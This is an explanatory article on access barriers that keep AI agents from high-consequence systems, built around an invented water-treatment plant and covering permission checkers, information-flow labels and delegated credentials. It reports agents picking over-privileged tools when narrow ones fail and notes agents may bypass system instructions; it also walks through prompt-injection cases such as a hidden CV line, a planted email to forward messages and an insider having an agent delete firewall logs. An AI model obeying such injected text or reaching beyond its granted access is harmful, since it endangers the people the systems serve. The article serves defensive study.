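# Access barriers between AI agents and high-consequence systems

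## What stands between an agent and a high-consequence resource

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Many of these tools are harmless, such as a web search or a calendar, but others can open a valve, release a payment or delete a production database. A high-consequence resource is a system, dataset or device where a wrong action can cause serious or irreversible harm. Organisations that let agents work near such resources depend on access barriers, meaning anything outside the model that prevents the agent from reaching the resource or acting on it. Examples include permission rules, credentials, isolated computers, human approval and safety devices at the resource. An organisation has to decide how far it can rely on these barriers, and whether it can ever rely on just one that nobody checks.

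The running example here is an invented water-treatment plant. An agent reads the plant's sensors and writes maintenance orders for the staff. It must never change the chemical dosing, since a wrong dose can harm the people who drink the water. The dosing controller is on the same network as the sensors, so the agent's ordinary work already connects it to the controller's network.

### From the model to the pump

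The model only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surrounding program, the runtime, turns that text into action. An event, such as a message or a scheduled trigger, activates the runtime. The runtime gathers the session history, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt and passes it to the model. The model returns a structured response, which the runtime checks for a tool call, a request to a program or service with its arguments. The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

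Suppose that one morning the water-works agent reads a low chlorine level and the model produces a tool call to raise the dosing rate. Before a pump turns any faster, the request has to get through several places, and each of them can be an enforcement point, where something stops the request or lets it through:

1. The runtime can refuse the call because it has no dosing tool, or because a permission rule excludes this tool or these arguments.
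2. A duty operator can reject the call, if the runtime holds such calls for approval.
3. The sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's code runs, can leave the code with no network route to the dosing controller.
4. The plant's control server can demand a credential (a key, token or certificate that it accepts as proof of authority), and the agent's credential may cover reading only.
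5. An interlock at the dosing controller can block an unsafe rate whoever asks for it.
6. The pump may simply be too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

How separate these protections are from one another depends on the installation. In many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, open-source systems that people run on their own machines, the model's output, tools, memory and file access all share one trust domain. A fault in that domain can affect both a component and the check on it. The control server and the dosing controller in the example run on other equipment, which is a good reason to put a barrier there.

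Permission to pass one point also does not imply permission to pass the next. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that every trust boundary needs its own authorisation decision, because permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. The water-works agent's permission to read the chlorine level does not entitle it to send plant data to an outside analysis service, still less to write to the controller.

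### Instructions and barriers

The easiest way to keep the agent away from the dosing is to write "do not change the dosing" into its prompt, but this works only if the model follows it. Pirch and colleagues found that agents keep such guidance, including security rules, in text files that shape the model's output but don't enforce anything, so later text can override it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* likewise warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote the document together and released it in May 2026.

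A barrier acts on the request, regardless of why the model made it. If the agent's credential does not cover dosing, the control server refuses every dosing call, whether it was a mistake, provoked by an attacker, or sensible.

Training the model to refuse does not make the instruction a barrier either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that such a guarantee is statistical, holding with a probability that depends on the input and the context. They imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting at least one through. Real attackers can do better by searching for inputs on which the model fails.

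The instruction is still worth writing because it should reduce the number of demands (occasions on which the barrier has to work), but it cannot replace the barrier.

### Principles from the 1970s

Computer security met a version of this problem when organisations began to share large computers among users whom they did not equally trust. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how to protect classified data from a malicious user who already had legitimate access to the machine. His panel's proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. One can write the list as a matrix, with those who act in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. For the water works, part of it might look like this:

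| | Sensor readings | Maintenance orders | Dosing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | read, create | no access |
| Maintenance planner | read | read, create, close | no access |
| Duty operator | read | read, create | read, change |

Specifying the matrix is easier than enforcing it. Anderson set three requirements for the enforcement mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough that one can be sure the analysis and tests are complete. He then checked a Honeywell operating system of the time against these requirements. Most of that system ran in a state that suspended the memory checks, so it did not always invoke the mechanism. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism did not help, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

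A language model does worse on the same test, because text can change its behaviour and nobody can analyse the model completely. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences built on such a model may be impossible. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the operating-system kernel, which must stay secure whatever the user does.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of them come up often in work on agents.

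Least privilege means that every program and user operates with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The water-works agent can write maintenance orders without dosing access, so it should not have that access, however well it behaves.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. At the works, the control server might check credentials correctly while an engineer's workstation has a direct connection to the dosing controller. If the agent can run commands on that workstation, the server's check protects very little.

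Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, so anything nobody has considered stays closed. The works could configure its runtime to allow only sensor reading and maintenance orders, or to allow everything except the dosing tool. These rules have the same effect until a software update adds a tool that loads complete plant settings, including dosing. Only the first rule would block the new tool.

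Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for this default also applies to barriers that nobody checks. When a mechanism works by granting permission, a mistake tends to block legitimate work, and people complain quickly. If it works by excluding access instead, a mistake tends to let something through, and people may never notice during normal use because normal users do not attempt what the rules forbid. A barrier in front of the dosing controller could therefore be useless for months while the plant runs normally.

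A related term, fail closed, means that the system refuses access if the program that checks permissions crashes. The agent then also stops writing maintenance orders, so staff at a plant that depends on those orders will feel some pressure to let requests through unchecked until somebody repairs the program.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Anderson's malicious user had an account on the machine, but an attacker who wants to misuse an agent may need only to get text in front of it. Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as material for its task but follows as an instruction. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and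 the model may treat that line as one of its instructions. At the water works, such a line could be in a supplier's manual or a contractor's note on an old repair.

SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command, so that the database engine never interprets the rest as one. Language models have no such division. They predict the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, including both the operator's instruction and the contractor's note. David C thinks that prompt injection may therefore never be completely preventable. Marking the untrusted text, or training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, makes attacks harder, but he warns readers against any product that claims to stop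 them.

A further difficulty, Christodorescu and colleagues point out, is that a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it comes across. For example, an agent learns how to use a tool from its documentation, and a good maintenance agent would follow a repair note that reads "check the seal before restarting". The note differs from an attack in who wrote it and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

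The damage that an injected instruction can do depends on the authority the agent holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the general pattern with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had given a compiler, the program that translates source code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user's request should not have been enough to overwrite that file, but the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

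Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later granted the licence. He favoured a design based on capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

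An agent with access to the dosing controller would be in the same position as Hardy's compiler. A contractor who may write repair notes but has no authority over chemicals could use a note to change the dosing through the agent. Hardy could fix the compiler by keeping its two authorities separate. That is much harder with a model. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of the widely used agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's information. Under that rule, the contractor's note could not lead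 to a dosing change, because the contractor has no authority to make one.

### Plans made at run time

Least privilege assumes that someone can say what access a job requires. This is reasonable for ordinary software. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and requests permissions to match, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such fixed program. It is given a task in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes.

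In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service that developers use to track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written this policy before the user set the task. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy should change, but by then the agent's context contains text from strangers. If the system derives the new permissions from that context, an attack hidden in the text could influence them. Clearing the context first is safe, but it discards what the agent has learned.

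Even a well-specified task leaves the agent to choose how to do it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Both methods produce the report, so a finished report doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. The water-works agent also has to choose its steps. To find out why a pump is drawing too much power, it might need the vibration history, then last year's repair notes, then the manufacturer's website, and no engineer could list these sources in advance.

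Uncertainty about the agent's plan makes it hard to state everything the agent will need, but no harder to state what it must never do. The ban on dosing holds for every plan the agent could make, and the works can enforce it at the control server by granting the agent's credential no dosing rights. The uncertainty matters much more for actions that are right for one task and wrong for another.

### Where agents belong

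The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering other solutions, including dropping low-value processes. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

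Operators are already going further than that. In the same guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. The reasons they acknowledge are that agents automate repetitive, well-defined work and adapt flexibly to circumstances. Broad access is part of the appeal. Pirch and colleagues tie an agent's usefulness closely to the range of features it supports, and in one of the agencies' scenarios a company gives its purchasing agent access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker then compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's authority to approve payments, leaving audit logs that look legitimate.

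These reasons of convenience and cost make a fair case for letting an agent read sensors and draft maintenance orders, where it saves staff time and a person can catch a bad order before acting on it, but a poor case for letting it set the dose. The agencies seem to expect that some organisations will give agents that kind of control anyway, since they also set out controls for high-stakes actions, such as human approval, that an organisation following their main advice would seldom need.

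The water-works agent is a borderline case under this advice. Its tasks are low-risk, but it performs them inside a critical system, and they remain low-risk only while it cannot reach the dosing controller. The agencies ask for mechanisms to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to higher-risk activities by itself. At the water works, the barrier in front of the dosing controller serves this purpose.

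## Rules that allow or refuse each action

An enforcement point in front of the dosing controller needs rules to apply. A permission rule states which tool calls may go ahead and under what conditions, and a program outside the model evaluates it each time the agent proposes an action. For the water-works agent, a short set of rules might read:

```
refuse  set_dose, load_settings   always
ask     create_order              if the job takes equipment out of service
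allow   create_order              if the equipment is on the maintenance register
allow   read_sensor               if the period is 30 days or less
refuse  everything else
```

Suppose the model proposes an order to replace the seal on pump 3, a job that requires staff to stop the pump. It calls `create_order` with arguments for the pump, the job and whether the pump has to stop. Before executing the call, the runtime passes it to a checker. The checker described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) collects the rules for that tool, puts those that forbid ahead of those that allow, and inserts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If none holds, the checker blocks the call, which is again the fail-safe default.

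The seal replacement falls under the second line, "ask", so the order waits for the duty operator. A job that leaves the pump running falls under the third line and goes ahead without approval. When Progent blocks a call, its checker can ask the user, end the run, or return an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. Shi and colleagues normally use the error message because it lets the agent continue with the rest of its task.

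No language model takes part in this evaluation, so the same call under the same rules always has the same result. However, the agent's model fills in the call's arguments. If the checker relies on the agent's entry for whether a job stops a pump, one wrong entry makes it treat a job that needs approval as routine. It would be safer for the checker to look up the job in the plant's own register.

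### Tools, arguments and data

The coarsest kind of rule limits which tools the agent can see. The water-works agent can't call a dosing tool that its runtime never offers, and an engineer can check this by reading the tool list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks include this kind of control but do not authorise each call by default.

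Allowing or refusing a whole tool is often too coarse. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that uses a model to select the tools a task needs and removes the rest. Because that defence ignores arguments, it either removed a tool the task needed or left the tool fully open to an attacker. It was less secure than Progent and completed fewer tasks. At the works, `create_order` has to stay available, but whether an order is routine or dangerous depends on the equipment and the job it names.

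Rules on arguments work best when the arguments are simple values. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds a check to Pi, a coding-agent toolkit with four built-in tools. Three of them take a file path, which a rule can compare with a permitted folder. The fourth takes a command as a single piece of text, which a rule can't judge without some way to determine what the command will do. The free-text field in a maintenance order poses the same problem. A rule can confirm that the order concerns pump 3 but will miss an instruction in that field for the fitter to turn up the chlorine.

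Rules can also limit how much data a call returns. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes resources as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission pairs part of the tree with an action such as read, write or create. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application determines which permissions the call needs. The checker subtracts those the agent already has and allows the call only if none remain. If an agent may read only January and requests events from 1 January to 15 February, the call fails because the agent lacks permission for the February dates, and a dashboard shows the user what is missing.

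When an agent uses a browser, AC4A hides the parts of each page that the agent has no permission to read before the agent sees it. The remaining data can still reveal information the agent has no permission to read. Sharma and Grossman mention an agent that can read only this week's calendar but learns about next week because an event is marked "weekly".

### Broad tools within reach

Narrow rules take work to write, and an organisation might hope that an agent will choose a narrow tool over a broad one when the narrow one is enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 544 invented tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might use a calendar reader or a broader tool that also opens the user's emails and files.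 The simulated low-privilege tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent had five turns. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every suitable lower-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did it in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks, which were the most similar in the test to running a water works, had some of the highest rates across the models.

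GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 cases, but it switched to one in 13 cases after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Several other models showed a similar pattern. The 30% figure therefore describes what agents do when their lower-privilege tools fail, and it probably overstates how often they use higher-privilege ones when nothing goes wrong. Real tools also seldom come in sets of six that can all do the same job.

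Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks. But the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at reducing these choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

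Telling the agent how much privilege each tool carries also helps. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. Showing the privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, it mainly made agents try the standard tools before switching to over-privileged ones. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer low privileges, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. Nearly half the scenarios were still either unfinished or finished with a risky tool. A works that does not want the agent to use the dosing tool should therefore not give the agent access to it.

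Add-ons that an organisation installs for its agents can also come with broad privileges. *SkillScope* (2026) covers 68,312 "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, and identifies 6,590 (almost one in ten) as over-privileged.

### Who writes the rules

An engineer can write the ban on dosing once, by hand, and keep it for every task. In Progent, the checker applies such permanent rules first, and no rule made later for a particular task can restore a call that they forbid. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a system in which a model proposes rules for an application during development, and developers review them before any agent uses them. The review matters because the checker also enforces mistaken rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes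 Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make errors when they write rules by hand.

Handwritten rules work for permissions that never change, but many permissions depend on the task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a model writes new rules for each request before the agent starts. That model receives the request and whatever the developer has decided to trust, such as email addresses and file names. It never receives the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions. Each rule comes with a plain-language reason so that a person can check it.

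Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 tasks involving files and email, with an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged five runs:

| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 |

The researchers also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. On these tasks, the derived rules hindered the agent no more than a crude fixed rule did, and they blocked an action that the fixed rule allowed. But the researchers invented the tasks and planted only one instruction, so the test is weak evidence of how well the rules would stop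 a determined attacker.

MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues presented in 2025, starts from the agent's plan instead of the user's request. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions that cover the steps the agent proposes. These permissions should fit the work more closely, but a poor plan can lead to more permissions than the task needs.

A third source of rules is the user's apparent preferences. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that predict which data a user would be willing to share, and one called Janus that applies standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant, which can consult the user. In AC4A, a model can infer the permissions that a blocked call needs and present them for approval. Another setting grants them automatically, which Sharma and Grossman say provides no security beyond a log. Preferences are a reasonable guide to who may see a calendar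 but a poor one for chemical dosing, where an operator's habit of approving requests late in a shift should not become a rule.

### Changing the rules during a task

Conseca fixes its rules before the agent reads anything untrusted, which is safe but inflexible. Shi and colleagues give an example where this would block legitimate work. A user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, and the initial rules allow only a search for that email. The email lists jobs, including summarising the user's recent mail and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. However, one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require another tool and which reaches the agent the same way as the legitimate request, as text returned by a tool.

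Progent lets a model propose new rules, then compares them with the old ones using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The new rules are a narrowing if they allow no call that the old rules would block. Narrowings take effect at once, and anything else counts as an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, limiting its messages to that name is a narrowing. Adding a tool to send email is an expansion, but so is adding the tools to read mail and post on Slack. The comparison does not show which of these is an attack, so whoever approves expansions has to decide.

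Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted attacks. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. In ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Requiring approval before permissions could grow therefore gave no protection, and the low attack success rates reflect how seldom the model that wrote the rules proposed a harmful permission. On AgentDojo, the initial rules without updates cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed review. The agent and the rule-writer in the main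 tests both used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

### Too wide and too narrow

A derived rule can be too wide and too narrow at the same time. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's rule lets the agent send email from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent". According to the attached reason, the recipient must be one of the work users on the email list, but the rule accepts any address at the company. The rule would also block a reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down".

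Conseca lost some tasks because its rules were too narrow. The agent tried to create an empty file before writing a summary into it, but the rules blocked that step because the task did not strictly need it, and the agent got stuck. Most of Progent's failures on ASB happened because its rules allowed too much. The attackers' tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without already knowing which to trust.

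The units in which rules grant permission can also affect how much access an agent gets. In AC4A, a calendar request for 1 January to 15 February could require permission for just those 46 days or, if the application's developer prefers simpler units, for all of January and February. With the simpler units, the user has to either grant access to the rest of February, which the agent doesn't need, or see the request fail.

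Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. To find out why a pump draws too much power, the water-works agent could read one sensor's history for a year or every sensor's history for a week. Either might be enough, and neither contains the other, so the principle of least privilege does not determine which to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that MiniScope settles such choices by assigning weights to permissions and computing the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. The result depends on the weights chosen, and an organisation that worries about commercial secrets might choose different ones from an organisation that worries about sabotage.

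*Beyond OAuth* (2026) ties permission more closely to the task. Its rules authorise one specific operation, including its details, instead of a type of operation such as "make a transfer". In its own benchmark, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack, but this is less reassuring because the same people built the system and the test. It will still be difficult to decide what a vague request permits, however precisely the rules can express the decision.

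### Where the data came from

A checker that checks only values may be unable to distinguish an email address the duty operator typed from one the agent copied from a contractor's note. Information-flow control labels data and sets rules for where the labelled data may go.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this idea to agents. It uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, but it has no tools. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and a policy checks these labels before every tool call.

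Suppose a maintenance planner asks the agent to summarise last month's repair notes and email the summary to the contractor named in the latest one. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them and find the address, and send the email. An instruction hidden in a note cannot add a dosing step, because the plan was complete before any model read the note. It could still change the address, but the address is labelled as coming from a note, so the policy can block plant data from being sent there. The labels do not stop a dishonest contractor from distorting the summary, because the quarantined model has to base it on the notes.

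Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection, though accounts differ on how many fewer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". Shi and colleagues, who offer a rival system, object that CaMeL makes the agent less useful and requires changes to its internal design.

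Some loss is hard to avoid with this design because the privileged model must plan without seeing the data. A request like "do whatever the latest repair note recommends" gives it very little to plan from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should help with long or intricate plans, but they can't make up for text that the planner must not read.

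### Permitted steps that add up

The works might have two chlorine pumps, one on duty and one on standby. Staff can service either one without affecting the water, so an operator has no reason to reject the agent's order to service one pump, and another operator on the next shift has no reason to reject its order to service the other. If both jobs fall on the same day, chlorine dosing stops, even though the agent never called a dosing tool.

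To catch this, the checker needs a record of the first order when it evaluates the second. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that keep such a history. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of an agent's interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass from one call to another. The works could add a rule that refuses an order for one chlorine pump while the other is out of service. But someone has to anticipate that combination, and the history has to be complete. If a fitter removes the standby pump without an order, the history will still show it as available.

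*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes barring agents from combining certain permissions, following a rule from Meta. Permissions are labelled with three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session, because with all three it can follow a hostile instruction, collect private data and send it out. The labels stay for the whole session, even after the agent's access ends, because its context still holds what it has read.

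The scheme also raises the cost of extra authority as the session approaches the forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the three properties already present, the cost is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one property present and 3 with two. The system always refuses the third property, regardless of cost.

The proposal is a research agenda and has no test results yet. It would be hard to apply at the water works, where the agent reads contractors' notes, which are untrusted, and writes maintenance orders, which change something. If the works regards its plant data as sensitive, the agent's ordinary job already has all three properties. The works could divide the job between one session that reads the notes and another that writes the orders, but the second would still need the first one's findings, and those findings would have to keep their labels.

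Permissions can also combine across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate. Their permissions must also span enough of the organisation to exceed a threshold that the organisation sets. If a scheduling agent reads the maintenance orders and can change plant settings, the water-works agent may be able to influence the dosing through that agent. An arrow shows only a possible influence, so it is a reason to look more closely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such accumulated effects among the main remaining gaps.

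### Calls the checker never sees

All these rules work only if the call reaches the checker. Shi and colleagues offer Progent in two forms, as a library inside the agent's program and as a proxy between the agent and its external tools. The proxy is easier to install because it requires no changes to the agent's code, but it does not check calls to the agent's built-in tools.

AC4A has a different gap, on web pages. It blocks a call to a program unless the agent has explicit permission, but on a page it restricts only the elements that somebody has linked to a permission. The agent can see and use everything else. This is practical, because most of a page is headings, logos and menus, but it reverses the fail-safe default. If a supplier added a settings button to the plant's monitoring page, the agent could use it until somebody noticed and wrote a rule for it.

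An agent that can run commands on the engineer's workstation bypasses the checker. It can then control the dosing unless the controller requires a credential that the agent lacks or someone has cut off the agent's route to the workstation.

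## Identities, credentials and delegated authority

The control server can stop the water-works agent from changing the dose only if it can distinguish the agent from the people who are allowed to change it. Often it can't, because the quickest way to connect an agent is for someone, such as the duty operator, to log in and let the agent use the session. Every request then arrives under the operator's name, so the agent can change the dose and do everything else the operator's account allows, without anyone at the works having to decide to give it that access.

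Borrowed logins also make the records unreliable. After a bad dose, the log names the operator even if an agent made the change. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report in *Back to the Future* (2026) that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. They see the same problem when an agent runs on someone's computer under that person's local account. The problem is most serious for payments and health records, where an organisation must be able to prove who authorised what.

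### An identity of its own

The alternative is to give the agent its own account, credentials and permissions. The works can then let the agent read sensors and create orders without dosing rights, and can suspend the agent without locking out the operator. Microsoft recommends that every agent have a dedicated identity with a named owner and a stated purpose. It also warns that revoking access becomes slow and incomplete when several agents share a secret.

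Advice differs on how long such an identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to claims that a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would check these claims at every critical operation to detect an altered agent. Microsoft prefers a stable identity with temporary permissions, which is easier to manage over the agent's life. The works could combine the two approaches by giving the agent one lasting account and each run a temporary credential that includes the code signature.

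A separate identity can also let people do things through the agent that their own permissions don't allow. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a company grants an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent acts as a confused deputy, deleting the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

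To prevent this, a run's permissions have to depend on both the agent and the person who started it. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, takes the overlap:

permissions for the run = task template ∩ person's authority ∩ agent's authority

The template lists the permissions this kind of task may need, and the resource's owner can restrict the agent's access further. If the duty operator starts a pump diagnosis, the agent does not receive the operator's dosing rights, because neither the template nor the agent's account includes them.

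The overlap is harder to apply when several people share an agent. Suppose the agent summarises a discussion using an incident report that only the duty operator may read, and the maintenance planner then asks about the summary. Restricting the agent to what both may read avoids a leak but makes it less useful to the operator. Silverlock would prefer to label every item in the agent's context with the authority used to obtain it, but he knows of no widely deployed system that does this from retrieval to answer.

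### From issue to expiry

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. An authorisation server issues the program a token to present to the service. The token's scopes are named permissions, such as `sensors.read`. For one run of the water-works agent, it might contain:

```
issuer         works authorisation server
audience       control server
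on behalf of   maintenance planner
actor          water-works agent
scope          sensors.read
expires        10:30
```

The audience is the service that the authorisation server issued the token for. The agent needs a second token with a different audience and scope to create orders on the maintenance server.

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and call tools, which uses OAuth for authorisation. If the control server offers its sensor readings through MCP, the token goes through these steps:

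1. The control server publishes details that let the client, the part of the agent's runtime that connects to it, find the right authorisation server. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes this compulsory.
2. The client requests a token and names the control server as the resource it wants to use. The Model Context Protocol's security rules (2026) require the client to name it so that the authorisation server can tie the token to that audience.
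3. The authorisation server decides what to grant and issues the token, with its scope and expiry time.
4. The client presents the token when it calls a tool. The control server checks that the token is valid and made for this server, then applies the scopes and its own rules. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer.
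5. The token expires at 10:30, or the works revokes it earlier.

The client must also verify the issuer when an authorisation response names one, and its credentials for one authorisation server are not valid at another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, these rules make a service less likely to accept something issued in a different trust context.

The protocol leaves some important decisions to the people who build the servers. Tokens have a fixed audience only if the authorisation server supports that feature. Silverlock also notes that MCP's authorisation rules set no policy for individual tools or arguments. A token with the scope `orders.create` lets the agent create orders on the maintenance server, but the server or the agent's runtime still has to reject an order that would stop both chlorine pumps.

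The revocation in the last step may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast and works even when that server is down, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The works can instead have the control server check the token with the authorisation server on every call. Each call then takes longer, and if the authorisation server fails, the control server has to refuse requests or accept tokens it cannot confirm. Microsoft advises organisations to build a shutdown mechanism that actually invalidates tokens and to practise using it.

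### Keeping the secret from the agent

The works can give a credential to an intermediary, a program outside the model that adds it to approved requests. When the model sends a request for pump 3's vibration readings, the intermediary checks the request, attaches the credential and returns only the readings. The model never receives the credential, so it cannot reveal it even if an instruction hidden in a repair note tells it to.

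In Silverlock's design, the agent's runtime has this role. He describes a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. Before the agent starts, a broker exchanges the service's broad identity for a credential that covers this task and lasts at most ten minutes. The runtime holds a separate cryptographic key, and the credential works only if the sender proves it has that key. The model receives neither the key nor a general tool for sending messages or web requests.

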